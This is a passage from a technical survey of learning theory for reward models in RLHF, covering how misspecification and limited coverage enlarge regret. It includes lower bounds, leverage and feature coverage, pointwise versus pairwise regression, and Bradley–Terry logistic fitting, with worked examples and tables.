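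Earlier work had shown that average error can grow by a factor of √C, but only for learners with restricted outputs or information. Amortila and colleagues remark that amplification is unavoidable for proper learners, which must return a function from F. The simplest case is a class that contains only r* + A from the two-response example, whose comparator error is √C times its data norm. A proper learner has to return this function however much data it sees. A learner that can return a function outside F could average the observed rewards of a2.

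This remark is about prediction error, which does not always lead to regret. If a2 is the better response and r* + A assigns it too high a reward, the greedy policy is still optimal.

*Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey, 2021) proves a lower bound on regret for online learning with K actions. It defines average misspecification as √B, where B is the smallest mean squared error that any function in the class F achieves when actions are chosen in the least favorable way F can induce. The bound covers policies that depend on the context (the equivalent of a prompt) only through functions in F, and random mixtures of such policies. Greedy methods choose actions this way, as does Thompson sampling, which acts on a randomly drawn function from F.

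Their construction divides the contexts into K equally likely intervals. In each interval a different action pays α, and all the others pay nothing. F contains only functions that ignore the context, so the best fit gives every action the same score, α/K. A policy that ignores the context earns α/K on average, while the optimal policy earns α. The difference is

(1 − 1/K) · α = √((K − 1) · B),

which is at least √(KB/2).

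If the data come from uniformly random actions, every deterministic policy has a coverage coefficient of K, and ε_data equals √B. The bound then has the familiar form √C · ε_data, up to a constant. For K = 100 and B = 0.0001, the regret is 0.0995, while √C · ε_data is 0.1. This regret is more than five times the bound from the proof by Lee and colleagues.

The loss persists with unlimited data because every policy in the restricted set ignores the context. The rewards have no noise, so a learner outside that set would need only a modest number of records to find the best action in each interval. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also give an algorithm, Safe-FALCON. Misspecification adds at most order √(KB) to its regret per round. The algorithm returns to an earlier policy when the rewards fall below what would be possible if the model were well specified, and it does not require B as an input.

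Huang, Block and colleagues place no restriction on the learner's policy, but they give the learner only π_ref and a trained reward model, without access to true rewards. For coverage limits of at least 16, they prove that some combination of true reward and reward model forces regret of at least ¼ · √C · ε_RM. Drawing more samples from π_ref cannot reveal the reward model's mistakes. A learner with reward records could correct those mistakes at a frequently repeated prompt, which is why the later construction needs so many prompts.

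| Lower bound | Learners it covers | Size | Persists in a fixed problem with unlimited reward data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortila and colleagues | Those that return a function in F | Comparator error of √C · ε_data | Yes |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Those whose policies use the context only through F | Regret of √(KB/2) | Yes |
| Huang, Block and colleagues | Any learner with a reward model but no reward records | Regret of ¼ · √C · ε_RM | Does not apply |
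| Lee and colleagues | Any learner | Regret of √C · ε_data/(4√2) | No |

Proofs of lower bounds for linear models also hide the best action among many, but they assume a small error at every point. In the theorem of Lee and colleagues, the error is instead measured on average, the class is finite, the dataset is fixed, and the learner may return any policy.

### The joint problem of coverage and misspecification

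In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2025) lists offline learning with both misspecification and partial coverage as a frontier open problem. Steier calls for a sharp account of how approximation error, sample size and coverage jointly limit policy quality, and for practical pessimistic algorithms that tolerate model error and adapt to the quality of the coverage.

For contextual bandits with a finite class and density-ratio coverage, the new theorem and the pessimistic upper bound largely answer the first request. If the learner knows limits on ε_data and C, and the data contain few responses per prompt, the best worst-case regret is of order

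√C · ε_data + R_max · √(C · log|F|/n).

A better algorithm can improve the constants or exploit additional structure, but it cannot improve this rate over the whole set of problems.

The answer does not automatically extend to Markov decision processes. Steier points out that misspecification in a Markov decision process can change which states matter for the optimal policy, and therefore what coverage the learner needs. This dependence does not arise in the bandit, because the learner's choices do not affect which prompts appear.

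The request for practical algorithms also remains open. Steier warns that pessimism cannot protect against systematic bias that does not show up as uncertainty. The density-ratio penalty accounts for such bias only if the learner has a useful bound on ε_data.

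## Coverage measured in features rather than probabilities

Density ratios are a demanding way to measure coverage, because they are enormous for any policy that always returns one particular long answer. A reward model can still score that answer from features it shares with other responses in the dataset. Feature coverage therefore requires only that the data vary enough in every feature direction.

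This weaker requirement also weakens the sup-norm guarantee. Disagreement-based regression keeps the coverage coefficient from multiplying ε_inf under density-ratio coverage, but under feature coverage alone the coefficient can multiply ε_inf as well, and no learner can prevent it.

### How least squares enlarges a small error

Let every function in F have the form f(x, a) = θ·φ(x, a), where φ(x, a) is a vector of d known features and θ is a vector of weights. The last layer of a neural reward model usually has this form. The feature coverage coefficient of a policy π is

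C_feat(π) = largest over θ of E_π[(θ·φ)²] / E_ref[(θ·φ)²].

C_feat(π) bounds how much the mean square of a linear function can grow when responses come from π instead of π_ref. It never exceeds the largest density ratio, and it can be finite when that ratio is infinite. The coefficient κ in the policy gradient bound of Agarwal and colleagues is of the same kind.

For a policy that always gives one response with features φ₀ at a single prompt, the coefficient equals

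ℓ(φ₀) = φ₀ᵀM⁻¹φ₀, where M = E_ref[φφᵀ].

Statisticians call ℓ the leverage. It is large when φ₀ points in a direction that the data barely contain.

Suppose f̄ = θ̄·φ is within ε_inf of r* everywhere, and write Δ = r* − f̄ for the residual. With unlimited data, the least-squares weights θ̂ satisfy Mθ̂ = E_ref[φ · r*]. Subtracting Mθ̄ = E_ref[φ · f̄] leaves M(θ̂ − θ̄) = E_ref[φ · Δ], so the prediction at φ₀ differs from that of f̄ by

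φ₀·(θ̂ − θ̄) = E_ref[(φ₀ᵀM⁻¹φ) · Δ].

Since |Δ| is at most ε_inf, the size of this shift is at most

ε_inf · E_ref|φ₀ᵀM⁻¹φ| ≤ ε_inf · √E_ref[(φ₀ᵀM⁻¹φ)²] = ε_inf · √ℓ(φ₀).

The total error at φ₀ is therefore at most (1 + √ℓ(φ₀)) · ε_inf. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) uses the same steps for data that the learner chooses.

#### An example with one rarely seen direction

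Suppose a prompt has three responses, a1, a2 and a3, with feature vectors (1, 0), (0, 0.1) and (0, 1). The reference policy assigns probability 1/2 to each of a1 and a2 and never produces a3. Only a2 contributes to the second feature's mean square under this policy, which is 0.005. The response a3 therefore has finite leverage, 1/0.005 = 200, even though its density ratio is infinite.

The true rewards are 0.5 for a1 and 0.05 for a2. If rewards were exactly linear, a3 would earn ten times as much as a2, which is 0.5, and least squares predicts exactly that. If the learner knows only that ε_inf is at most 0.05, the reward of a3 could be 0, because the weights (0.5, 0) predict 0.5, 0 and 0, which is wrong only for a2, by 0.05. It could also be 1, because the weights (0.5, 1) predict 0.5, 0.1 and 1, with the same error. Least squares is off by 0.5 in both cases, ten times ε_inf.

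No other method can do better in both cases, because the data are identical. If a learner chooses a3 with probability q, it loses at least 0.5q when a3 earns 0 and at least 0.5(1 − q) when a3 earns 1. One of these losses is at least 0.25. A pessimistic learner that always chooses a1 has a regret of 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

The same argument works for other levels of coverage. Replacing 0.1 by a smaller number s raises the leverage of a3 to C = 2/s² and lets its two possible rewards differ by 2ε_inf/s = √(2C) · ε_inf. If the reward of a1 lies halfway between them, every learner has regret in one case of at least

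√C · ε_inf/(2√2).

The greedy learner's regret after a least-squares fit is at most 2(1 + √C) · ε_inf, which has the same order. This lower bound holds in a fixed problem with unlimited data, whereas the lower bound of Lee and colleagues uses a number of misspecified prompts that grows with the dataset.

The data norm would be even less informative here. The weights (0.5, 0.5) fit a1 and a2 perfectly, so ε_data is zero whatever the reward of a3 is. The sup norm at least limits that reward to between −0.05 and 1.05.

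This changes once a3 appears in the data. The table shows the case where a3 earns 1 and some probability moves from a2 to a3.

| Probability of a3 in the data | Density ratio for always giving a3 | Leverage of a3 | Least-squares error on a3, unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite | 200 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 167 | 0.42 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 67 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.6 | 0.02 |

In the second row, least squares is still off by more than eight times ε_inf, but a learner with enough records could now avoid this error by averaging the observed rewards of a3.

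### When the learner chooses the data

An offline learner must accept whatever leverage π_ref produces. A learner that could choose its data could reduce the largest leverage, but not below the number of features d, because the average leverage E_ref[φᵀM⁻¹φ] equals d under any data distribution. The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, a 1960 result on the design of experiments, shows that some distribution makes the largest leverage exactly d. In the example, sampling a1 and a3 with probability 1/2 each reduces the largest leverage from 200 to 2.

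The best possible design therefore reduces the multiplier of ε_inf to √d. Lattimore and colleagues use this to choose among k actions whose rewards are nearly linear in their features. The learner observes the rewards of at most 4d · log log d + 16 actions, fits them by weighted least squares and picks the action with the highest predicted reward. Without noise, the reward of the chosen action is within 2(1 + √(2d)) · ε_inf of the best, however large k is.

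They also prove that the factor √d is necessary in general. A d-dimensional space contains at most d exactly perpendicular vectors but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. The proof gives each action one such vector as its features and sets every reward to 0 except one, which is 1. If θ is the feature vector of the rewarded action, the linear prediction is exactly 1 for that action and close to 0 for all others, so the sup-norm error is small. But observing a reward of 0 rules out only one action, so the learner has to try about half the actions on average.

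Scaling this construction shows that to come within δ of the best action, for any δ above ε_inf, a learner may need at least

½ · exp((d − 1)/8 · (ε_inf/δ)²)

observations. With 1,001 features, coming within 2ε_inf can take about 19 trillion observations, whereas about 7,800 are enough to come within 92ε_inf. This assumes that k is large enough for the construction. With few actions, the learner can try them all and ignore the features.

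The core of this argument comes from Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*. They prove that finding a near-optimal policy in a Markov decision process with H steps per episode can require a number of episodes exponential in H, even if linear functions approximate the long-run value of every action under every policy with a sup-norm error of order √(H/d). The link with the bandit is that H yes-or-no decisions produce 2^H possible sequences, and fitting that many nearly perpendicular vectors into d dimensions introduces an error of about √(H/d).

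Du and colleagues attribute the difficulty to distribution mismatch, since the learner does not know on which distribution its regression should be accurate. Exploration in the usual sense is not the obstacle, because the result holds even if the learner knows all the transitions and can start from any state. They report that Van Roy and Dong (2019) also extended the lower bound to linear bandits and proved an upper bound that matches its dependence on d and the approximation error. According to Lattimore and colleagues, Van Roy and Dong's analysis uses the eluder dimension, which measures how many observations it takes before a function's remaining values become predictable.

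Lattimore and colleagues note that if the test responses come from the same distribution as the training data, least squares on n noiseless records has a mean squared error of order d/n + ε_inf². The approximation term has no factor of d. The factor √d appears only when the learner needs accuracy at a particular response, such as the one it intends to choose.

All of these lower bounds concern the worst problem with a given dimension and error. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2026) identifies conditions on the problem and the model class under which the average regret of standard online algorithms falls to zero, even with arbitrarily large misspecification. Large reward errors do no harm if they leave the best action ranked first. But such conditions depend on the true reward, so a guarantee that assumes only a bound on ε_inf can't rely on them.

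### Why density ratios make a difference

Amortila and colleagues use these lower bounds to separate two kinds of coverage in offline reinforcement learning. For each f in F, let apx[f] be a function in F within ε_inf of the Bellman backup Tf. Their Bellman transfer coefficient C_transfer is the largest value, over functions f and the policies considered, of

E_π[(f − apx[f])²] / E_data[(f − apx[f])²].

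In the bandit, the backup of every function is r*, so apx[f] is f̄. If the class is linear, f − f̄ is also linear, so C_transfer is the largest feature coverage coefficient among the policies.

The more common definition uses f − Tf instead. The two definitions agree when there is no approximation error but can differ greatly under misspecification. In the three-response example without a3 in the data, the weights (0.5, 0.5) have no error on the data and an error of 0.5 on a3, so the more common coefficient is infinite, while the version with apx[f] is 200.

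Amortila and colleagues state that the linear lower bounds extend to offline learning with general function classes. If only C_transfer is bounded, an error of order ε_inf · √C_transfer is unavoidable even with unlimited data. Under all-policy concentrability, which bounds density ratios by C_conc, disagreement-based regression avoids the √C_transfer factor. C_transfer is never larger than C_conc, so a guarantee based on C_transfer covers more datasets, including some that are too uninformative for any method to avoid this factor.

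In the example, the density ratio of 1,000 affects only how many records the method needs. With the recommended threshold of 0.15, the method compares the weights (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1) only on responses where their predictions differ by at least 0.15. They differ by 0.1 on a2 and by 1 on a3, so every informative record contains a3. If a3 never appears, the two functions tie. If it appears once in a thousand draws, the comparison favors the correct function, and with unlimited data the method's error on a3 is below 4ε_inf, or 0.2, compared with 0.42 for least squares.

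The same division exists in online learning. Amortila and colleagues obtain a similar guarantee under coverability, which requires some fixed distribution to have bounded density ratios for every policy considered. The learner does not need to know that distribution or have data from it. A learner cannot avoid the multiplier under structural conditions based on Bellman errors, such as Bellman rank, because the hard linear problems satisfy them.

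For a language model, density ratios for individual texts are usually too large to be useful. Feature coverage may be good, but it allows the approximation error to grow by a factor of √C_feat. A reward model with well-covered features can therefore be accurate on new responses if the true reward is almost exactly linear in those features, but a moderate ε_inf combined with high leverage can make its scores meaningless.

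### The exact factor for least squares

The factor √ℓ is itself often pessimistic. Its derivation used two inequalities. The first is exact for the worst residual, which equals ε_inf or −ε_inf according to the sign of φ₀ᵀM⁻¹φ. The second, Cauchy–Schwarz, can lose a lot. Leaving it out gives the factor

Λ = largest over φ₀ of E_ref|φ₀ᵀM⁻¹φ|,

which is the Lebesgue constant of the least-squares projection.

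In the example where a3 has probability 0.001, Λ is 8.5 and √ℓ is 12.9. The gap is much wider in a table with 100 equally common cells. Every cell there has leverage 100, so the leverage bound multiplies ε_inf by 10, although Λ is 1.

Maran and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*, report that their earlier paper, *Beyond Least Squares* (2025), showed that this factor is exact and intrinsic to minimizing squared loss. A sharper proof therefore cannot remove it, though different features or a different data distribution can lower it. They also note that a more complex model may perform worse even with infinite data. Adding features cannot raise ε_inf, but it can raise Λ by more than it lowers ε_inf.

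Their 2026 paper extends the analysis to kernel ridge regression, which fits a function in a space with possibly infinitely many features and penalizes its size. At any fixed input, the error is with high probability at most a noise term, a term for the size of the approximating function, and

(1 + Λ + o(1)) · ε_inf,

where o(1) vanishes as the data grow. Here the effective dimension d_eff plays the role of d. It adds up the features, counting each by how little the penalty shrinks it. If every feature is bounded by one after scaling to unit mean square, Λ is at most √d_eff.

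For some kernels, Λ is far smaller. Maran and Szepesvári prove that Λ grows only logarithmically as the penalty weakens if the inputs are one-dimensional, the features are the sines and cosines of a Fourier series, and higher frequencies get less weight. Periodic versions of the widely used Matérn kernels satisfy these conditions. For products of such kernels in m dimensions, the bound is the logarithm raised to the power 2m − 1.

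That power limits the practical gain. In three dimensions, a logarithm equal to 10 becomes 100,000 when raised to that power. Ignoring constants, this improves on √d_eff only if the effective dimension exceeds ten billion. Reward models use features with thousands of dimensions, and the result does not help there unless the reward has a much simpler structure. Maran and Szepesvári also construct kernels for which Λ is of order √d_eff, so a small effective dimension does not guarantee mild amplification.

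### Optimal factors for estimating values

In a bandit, the data norm has no multiplier if the learner is judged on the data distribution and the loss matches the norm. *Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression* (2026) proves that squared-loss fitting has no constant approximation factor for average absolute error. In the earlier two-response example, if A's error on a2 is 0.501, least squares selects B, although B's average absolute error is 0.05 and A's is about 0.005. The ratio of B's error to A's can be arbitrarily large if a2 is rarer.

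Over several steps, the approximation error can be multiplied even when the loss and the norm match. *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation* (Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári, 2023) studies how well a learner can estimate the long-run value of each state under one fixed policy. The data contain states drawn from some distribution, their rewards and the states that followed. The multiplier, called the approximation factor, is the learner's error with unlimited data divided by the error of the best linear function in the same norm.

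They analyze least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD), which looks for weights such that the predicted value of a state agrees with its reward plus the discounted predicted value of the next state. With φ for the features of a state and φ′ for those of the next one, the weights solve Aθ = b, where

A = E_data[φ(φ − discount · φ′)ᵀ] and b = E_data[φ · reward].

With a single feature, if φ′ is larger than φ by just enough to make A zero, the weight drops out of the equation and the method cannot determine it. When A is close to singular, small errors in the equation cause large errors in the weights.

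In the data norm, the factor for LSTD is at most

√(1 + (G/s)²).

G is the largest ratio by which a function's data norm can grow when we replace each state's value with the discounted average value of the next state and project the result onto the linear class. The number s measures how close A is to singular, and is the smallest singular value of A after rescaling the features to remove correlations. With G = 2 and s = 0.1, the factor is about 20. If the feature vectors have length at most one, the factor in the sup norm is at most 1 + 2/σ, where σ is the smallest singular value of A itself.

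Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári prove that no estimator can improve on these factors by more than a constant in the worst case, at least when G/s is large or, for the sup norm, when σ is small and the discount factor is close to 1. The sup-norm result does not need G because a small ε_inf, unlike a small data-norm error, limits the error at the next states, including those missing from the data.

The factor can also be infinite. In one construction, there are two states and the data contain only the first, whose value depends on the reward of the second. For example, if the second state repeats forever with reward r and the discount factor is 0.9, the first state's value is 9r. A linear function can match that value exactly, so the best data-norm error is zero. But r cannot be determined from the data, so every estimator is wrong for some r, and dividing its error by zero gives an infinite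 factor.

Another construction has five states, three of which appear in the data, with G finite and s equal to zero. The linear class lies entirely within the set of value functions that are indistinguishable from the data, so infinitely many of its members are equally plausible. Bounding G or s alone therefore does not guarantee a finite factor.

Data that contain every state help in the sup norm. If the learner can tell all states apart, it can eventually estimate every reward and transition, and then choose the best linear function in either norm. If it sees only the features, several states may look identical. It can then treat each group of identical-looking states as one state and estimate the group's average reward and transitions. With H equal to 1/(1 − discount factor), this gives a sup-norm factor of 2H, and no estimator that sees only the features can guarantee a smaller one.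 The resulting function need not be linear, and projecting it onto the linear class raises the guaranteed factor to 1 + 2H.

| Data with unlimited records | Factor in the data norm | Factor in the sup norm |
|---|---|---|
| Any distribution over states | Order √(1 + (G/s)²), possibly infinite | Order 1 + 2/σ, possibly infinite |
| Every state, seen only through its features | Order √(1 + (G/s)²), possibly infinite | 2H |
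| Every state, individually identified | 1 | 1 |

The data norm is still inadequate when states are grouped by features, because a common state may lead to a rare state with the same features. A reward error at the rare state hardly affects the data norm but changes the value of the common state. The factor by which the value error can exceed the error in the data norm grows without limit as the rare state becomes rarer.

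## Reward error that preference data cannot see

Every bound so far includes the whole gap between a function f and the true reward r*, but part of that gap may be harmless. If f exceeds r* by the same amount on every response to a prompt, it still ranks the responses correctly, and a greedy learner chooses the right one. Many RLHF datasets record only which of two responses a person preferred, so they cannot reveal this kind of error.

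The standard model of such data is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that a person prefers response a to response a' at prompt x with probability

σ(r*(x, a) − r*(x, a')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal rewards give a preference probability of 50%, a reward difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 5 gives 99.3%. Adding a term b(x) that depends only on the prompt changes none of these probabilities, because it cancels in the difference. It does not change regret either, because all policies face the same prompts and b adds the same amount to each policy's value.

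If f = r* + b, then f leads to no regret, but all three norms still include b in the error. The sup norm is the largest absolute value of b, the data norm is its root-mean-square, and the comparator error is its average absolute value.

Prompt-only terms matter when a policy has to reach an absolute level of reward. In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, Latham and Moharrami (2026) study a learner that maximizes one group's reward while keeping a protected group's average reward above a fixed threshold. A prompt-only shift can determine whether a policy meets the threshold, and no number of comparisons can reveal that shift. They point out that requiring a given improvement over the reference policy avoids the problem, though this is a different constraint.

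### The centered error

Centering, which earlier sharpened √C to √(C − 1), removes the prompt-only part of an error function g = f − r*. The centered error is

g_c(x, a) = g(x, a) − (average of g at x over responses from π_ref).

Its mean square on the data is the variance of g among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one draw, so

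‖g_c‖_data² = ½ · E[(g(x, a) − g(x, a'))²],

where a and a' are independent responses from π_ref. The centered error is therefore the error in reward differences, up to a factor of √2.

In the running example, where C = 100, error function A is off by 0.5 only on the rare response a2, and B is off by 0.05 on both responses.

| Error function | Data norm | Centered data norm | √C × data norm | √(C − 1) × centered norm |
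|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.0497 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| B | 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Centering leaves A almost unchanged and reduces B to zero, as it should, because B never affects the choice of response. The sup norm can be corrected in a similar way. Subtracting the best prompt-only term leaves half the largest gap between the errors on two responses to the same prompt, which is 0.25 for A and 0 for B.

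Let ε_cen be the smallest centered data norm that any function in F achieves. It is never larger than ε_data, and it can be zero when ε_data is large.

### Pointwise and pairwise regression

A learner with numerical rewards can choose whether to fit the rewards themselves or the differences between them. Lee and colleagues compare the two methods on data with n_x prompts and k responses to each, or n = n_x · k records in total. Pointwise regression is ordinary least squares. Pairwise regression needs at least two responses per prompt and minimizes the average, over pairs of responses to the same prompt, of

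((f(x, a) − f(x, a')) − (r − r'))²,

where r and r' are the observed rewards. The learner does not have to enumerate the pairs, because subtracting each prompt's average residual from its residuals gives the same loss, up to a constant factor.

Their main assumption is weak realizability, which says that r*(x, a) = f*(x, a) + b*(x) for some f* in F. The term b* can be any function of the prompt, so ε_data may be large, but ε_cen is zero. Let R_F be the largest absolute value of any function in F, R_max the limit on the size of observed rewards, and var the noise variance. For a finite class, Lee and colleagues prove that each of these bounds on the squared centered error holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

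- Pointwise: 2ε_data² + [(22R_F² + 4R_F · R_max)/n_x + 18 · var/n] · log(|F|/δ)
- Pairwise: (8/3) · [7R_F²/n_x + (12 · var + 8R_F · R_max)/n] · log(2|F|/δ)

The approximation term appears only in the pointwise bound. With unlimited prompts, the pairwise bound falls to zero, and so does the regret of a pessimistic learner that uses it, even though r* is not in F. The pairwise bound also divides the R_F · R_max term by the number of records instead of the number of prompts, which helps when b* makes the rewards much larger than the functions in F. Both bounds keep a term in 1/n_x, because more responses to the same prompts give no information about new prompts.

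A separate theorem shows that the approximation term can cause real regret. It uses the construction behind the earlier two-prompt case, in which least squares selected a function that ranked the responses wrongly. Here a1 is better than a2 by R_max/8 at both prompts.

The greedy learner then loses R_max/8 after pointwise regression and nothing after pairwise regression. With 100 prompts, the pointwise method makes this mistake with probability above 99.9%, however many responses each prompt has, while the pairwise method fails with probability below 10⁻²⁰. Because the rewards in this construction have no noise, a single prompt with both responses in the data rules out the wrong function; with noisy rewards, it would take more such prompts.

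#### What differencing costs

Pairwise regression ignores absolute reward levels, which can hurt when F contains r*. Lee and colleagues find that neither method is always better for linear classes, and that the comparison depends partly on leverage, which measures how rarely the data vary in a given feature direction.

Suppose there is a single prompt with two responses, and π_ref gives the rare one 1% of the time. The only feature equals 1 for the common response and 2 for the rare one. Pointwise regression learns the feature's weight from every record, and its largest leverage is about 3.9. Pairwise regression learns only from the 2% of pairs that contain both responses, and the corresponding leverage is about 50. Pointwise regression is at a disadvantage when a feature is present at only 1% of prompts but is the same for every response to a prompt. It has to estimate the feature's weight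 from few records, whereas the feature cancels in pairwise regression.

These leverages enter the error bounds only through terms that shrink like 1/n², so they matter most in small datasets. A simulation with 200 prompts and eight sampled responses per prompt shows both effects. The true reward depends mainly on one property of the response. The data policy favors one value of that property at each prompt and gives the other with probability q. The simulation also adds a prompt-only shift of size β. The table shows the greedy learner's regret after pointwise regression minus its regret after pairwise regression, so positive numbers mean the pairwise method did better.

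| q | β = 0 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.839 | −0.833 | −0.815 | −0.747 | −0.569 |
| 0.02 | −0.004 | +0.001 | +0.019 | +0.081 | +0.249 |
| 0.2 | −0.0002 | +0.002 | +0.009 | +0.034 | +0.125 |

When q = 0, no prompt has responses with both values of the property that matters, so pairwise regression learns nothing about that property. Pointwise regression can still learn about it by comparing rewards across prompts. When q is positive, pointwise regression has only a tiny advantage even without a shift, and pairwise regression does better under a moderate shift.

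Lee and colleagues also tried mixing the two losses and choosing the mixture by its pairwise loss on held-out prompts. Its regret was close to the better method's whenever q was positive, but higher at q = 0, because the held-out pairwise loss does not detect the same property either.

#### A test on language model responses

The same paper tests both methods on 1,000 prompts from seven datasets of chat, mathematics, coding and summarization tasks. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated 1,000 responses to each prompt. The researchers represented each response by 3,072 numbers, averaged from the model's final layer, and treated an existing reward model's scores as the true rewards. They repeated the experiment with three reward models.

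Both methods fitted linear functions to the same scored responses for 800 prompts, with 2 to 512 responses per prompt. Each fitted function then chose one of the 1,000 responses to each of the 200 remaining prompts. Regret was the reward of the best response minus the reward of the chosen one.

With 64 or more scored responses per prompt, pairwise regression had lower average regret for all three reward models, and the 95% confidence intervals over five random splits excluded zero. With 512 responses, it reduced average regret by 9.7% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, 13.0% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and 24.0% for ArmoRM.

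The paper concludes that the better method depends on how many scored responses each prompt has. This is consistent with the theory, but the paper acknowledges that the experiment does not isolate the cause of the improvement. The true rewards also came from reward models instead of people, so it is still unknown how much of the approximation error in human ratings depends only on the prompt.

A smaller experiment used the fitted rewards to guide a search for solutions to 100 competition mathematics problems. With a linear function, a pairwise method trained on binary preferences solved 16 problems and pointwise regression solved 15. With a small neural network, they solved 13 and 10. These differences are small and come from one search run per method, so they are weak evidence that the pairwise method is better.

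### What differencing cannot remove

If a rater scores every answer to a political question equally harshly, the error depends only on the prompt and cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. An error from giving extra credit for length remains after the subtraction because it varies between responses.

Misspecification amplification can then return in full. Let π_ref give a1 and a3 49.5% of the time each and a2 1% of the time. The true rewards are 0.5 for a1 and a3, and 0.9 for a2. F contains two functions:

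| | Score of a1 | Score of a3 | Score of a2 | Squared centered error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.401 | 0.002465 |
| Second function | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.002475 |

With unlimited data, pairwise regression picks the first function, and the greedy learner loses 0.4. The second function would have led it to a2. Pairwise regression fails here, as least squares did earlier, because the rare response has too little weight in the average.

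With unlimited data, the pessimistic learner's regret after pairwise regression is at most 2ε_cen · √(C(π_comp) − 1). Centering therefore replaces ε_data with a smaller error but keeps a coverage factor. The earlier lower bound for arbitrary learners still applies, up to a constant, because centering removes at most half of the mean squared error in that bound's construction. Lee and colleagues leave to future work whether weak realizability is a good approximation for language models.

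### Fitting preferences with the logistic loss

When the data contain only preferences, the usual method is maximum likelihood. The learner picks the f in F that gives the observed choices the highest probability under the Bradley–Terry model, which is the same as minimizing the logistic loss. For a given pair, let p be the true probability that a person prefers the first response, and p_f the probability according to f. The expected loss is

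−p · log p_f − (1 − p) · log(1 − p_f),

which equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p to p_f. With unlimited data, the fit therefore converges to the function whose preference probabilities are closest to the true ones, in this divergence, on average over the compared pairs. This function may not have the most accurate reward differences.

The reason is that σ is almost flat for large differences. Raising a reward difference from 0 to 1 raises the preference probability by 23 percentage points, but raising it from 5 to 6 adds only 0.4 points. Suppose two prompts are equally common, with two equally likely responses each, and the true reward differences are 0 and 5. One function in F gives differences of 0.5 and 5, and another gives 0 and 7. The first function's error increases the expected logistic loss on its prompt by 0.031, and the second's by 0.008. Minimizing the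 loss therefore selects the second function, although its squared error in the reward difference is 16 times as large.

That mistake does no harm by itself, because the better response at each prompt still ranks first. Harm is more likely when the data mainly compare two strong responses with weak ones. If the strong responses have rewards 5 and 7 higher than the weak ones, people prefer them to the weak ones 99.3% and 99.9% of the time. A function that swaps the two strong responses' rewards adds less than 0.01 to the loss on each of these comparisons, but a greedy learner that follows it gets 2 less reward.

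#### How much the flat tails inflate the error

A short derivation bounds the effect. Assume that r* and every function in F lie between −B and B, so that reward differences lie between −2B and 2B. Latham and Moharrami use the fact that the slope of σ on this range is at least 1/T, where

T = 2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B).

The slope is never more than 1/4. Let D* be the true reward difference in a pair and D the difference according to f. The excess loss from using D instead of D* is the gap at D between the curve log(1 + e^z) and its tangent at D*. Since the second derivative of this curve is the slope of σ,

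(D − D*)²/(2T) ≤ excess loss ≤ (D − D*)²/8.

If both responses in each pair come from π_ref, the average of (D − D*)² is twice the squared centered norm. The function with the smallest centered error therefore has an average excess loss of at most ε_cen²/4. The logistic fit has an excess loss no larger than this, and the left inequality turns that loss back into a centered error of at most

½√T · ε_cen = ½(e^B + e^(−B)) · ε_cen.

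| Rewards between | Largest possible factor |
|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 1.5 |
| −2 and 2 | 3.8 |
| −3 and 3 | 10 |
| −5 and 5 | 74 |

Pairwise regression on numerical rewards has a factor of 1 in the same limit. The logistic factor is a worst case and is close to 1 when all the rewards are close together. It multiplies the coverage factor, so with rewards between −2 and 2 and C = 100, a pessimistic learner's regret bound is about 75 times ε_cen.

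With finite data, the tails also increase the estimation error. The confidence bound that Latham and Moharrami use for linear rewards has a leading term proportional to T divided by the square root of the number of comparisons. More comparisons reduce that term, but Latham and Moharrami note that the approximation error need not vanish under misspecification. Lee and colleagues leave open whether their tradeoff between pointwise and pairwise regression has a counterpart for the logistic loss.

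### Coverage of reward differences

Since preferences determine rewards only up to a prompt-only term, they cannot determine the value J(π) of a policy. They can determine how much better π is than a baseline policy π_base. A coverage coefficient for preference data can therefore compare the error in that difference with the error on the compared pairs. One way to write it, with g = f − r*, is

C_diff(π) = largest over f in F of |E_π[g] − E_base[g]| / √E_pairs[(g(x, a) − g(x, a'))²].

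Prompt-only errors cancel in both the numerator and the denominator. If the baseline is π_ref and both responses in each pair come from it, the numerator is at most √(C(π) − 1) · ‖g_c‖_data by Cauchy–Schwarz, and the denominator is √2 · ‖g_c‖_data. Hence

C_diff(π) ≤ √((C(π) − 1)/2).

The coefficient can be much smaller than this because it depends only on errors that functions in F can make. For example, if F is a linear class that contains r*, the data need to cover only features that differ between responses to the same prompt.

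This kind of coverage suits pessimistic learners that compare policies with a baseline. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, choose the policy with the best value under an adversarial reward function, which minimizes the sum of the preference loss and a reward term that penalizes high estimated values. They prove that with N comparisons the regret against any policy is of order

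C_coverage² · √(complexity of the reward class / N),

up to logarithms, where C_coverage measures how well the comparisons cover that policy. According to Liu and colleagues, an earlier method by Zhan and colleagues also plans against a pessimistic reward, but takes it from a confidence region.

Liu and colleagues assume that the true reward is in the class, so their bound has no approximation term. A confidence region likewise protects the learner only if it contains the true reward, up to a prompt-only term. Without this assumption, C_diff can be infinite, because some f in F may match every compared pair exactly and still be wrong about a response that never appears in the data.

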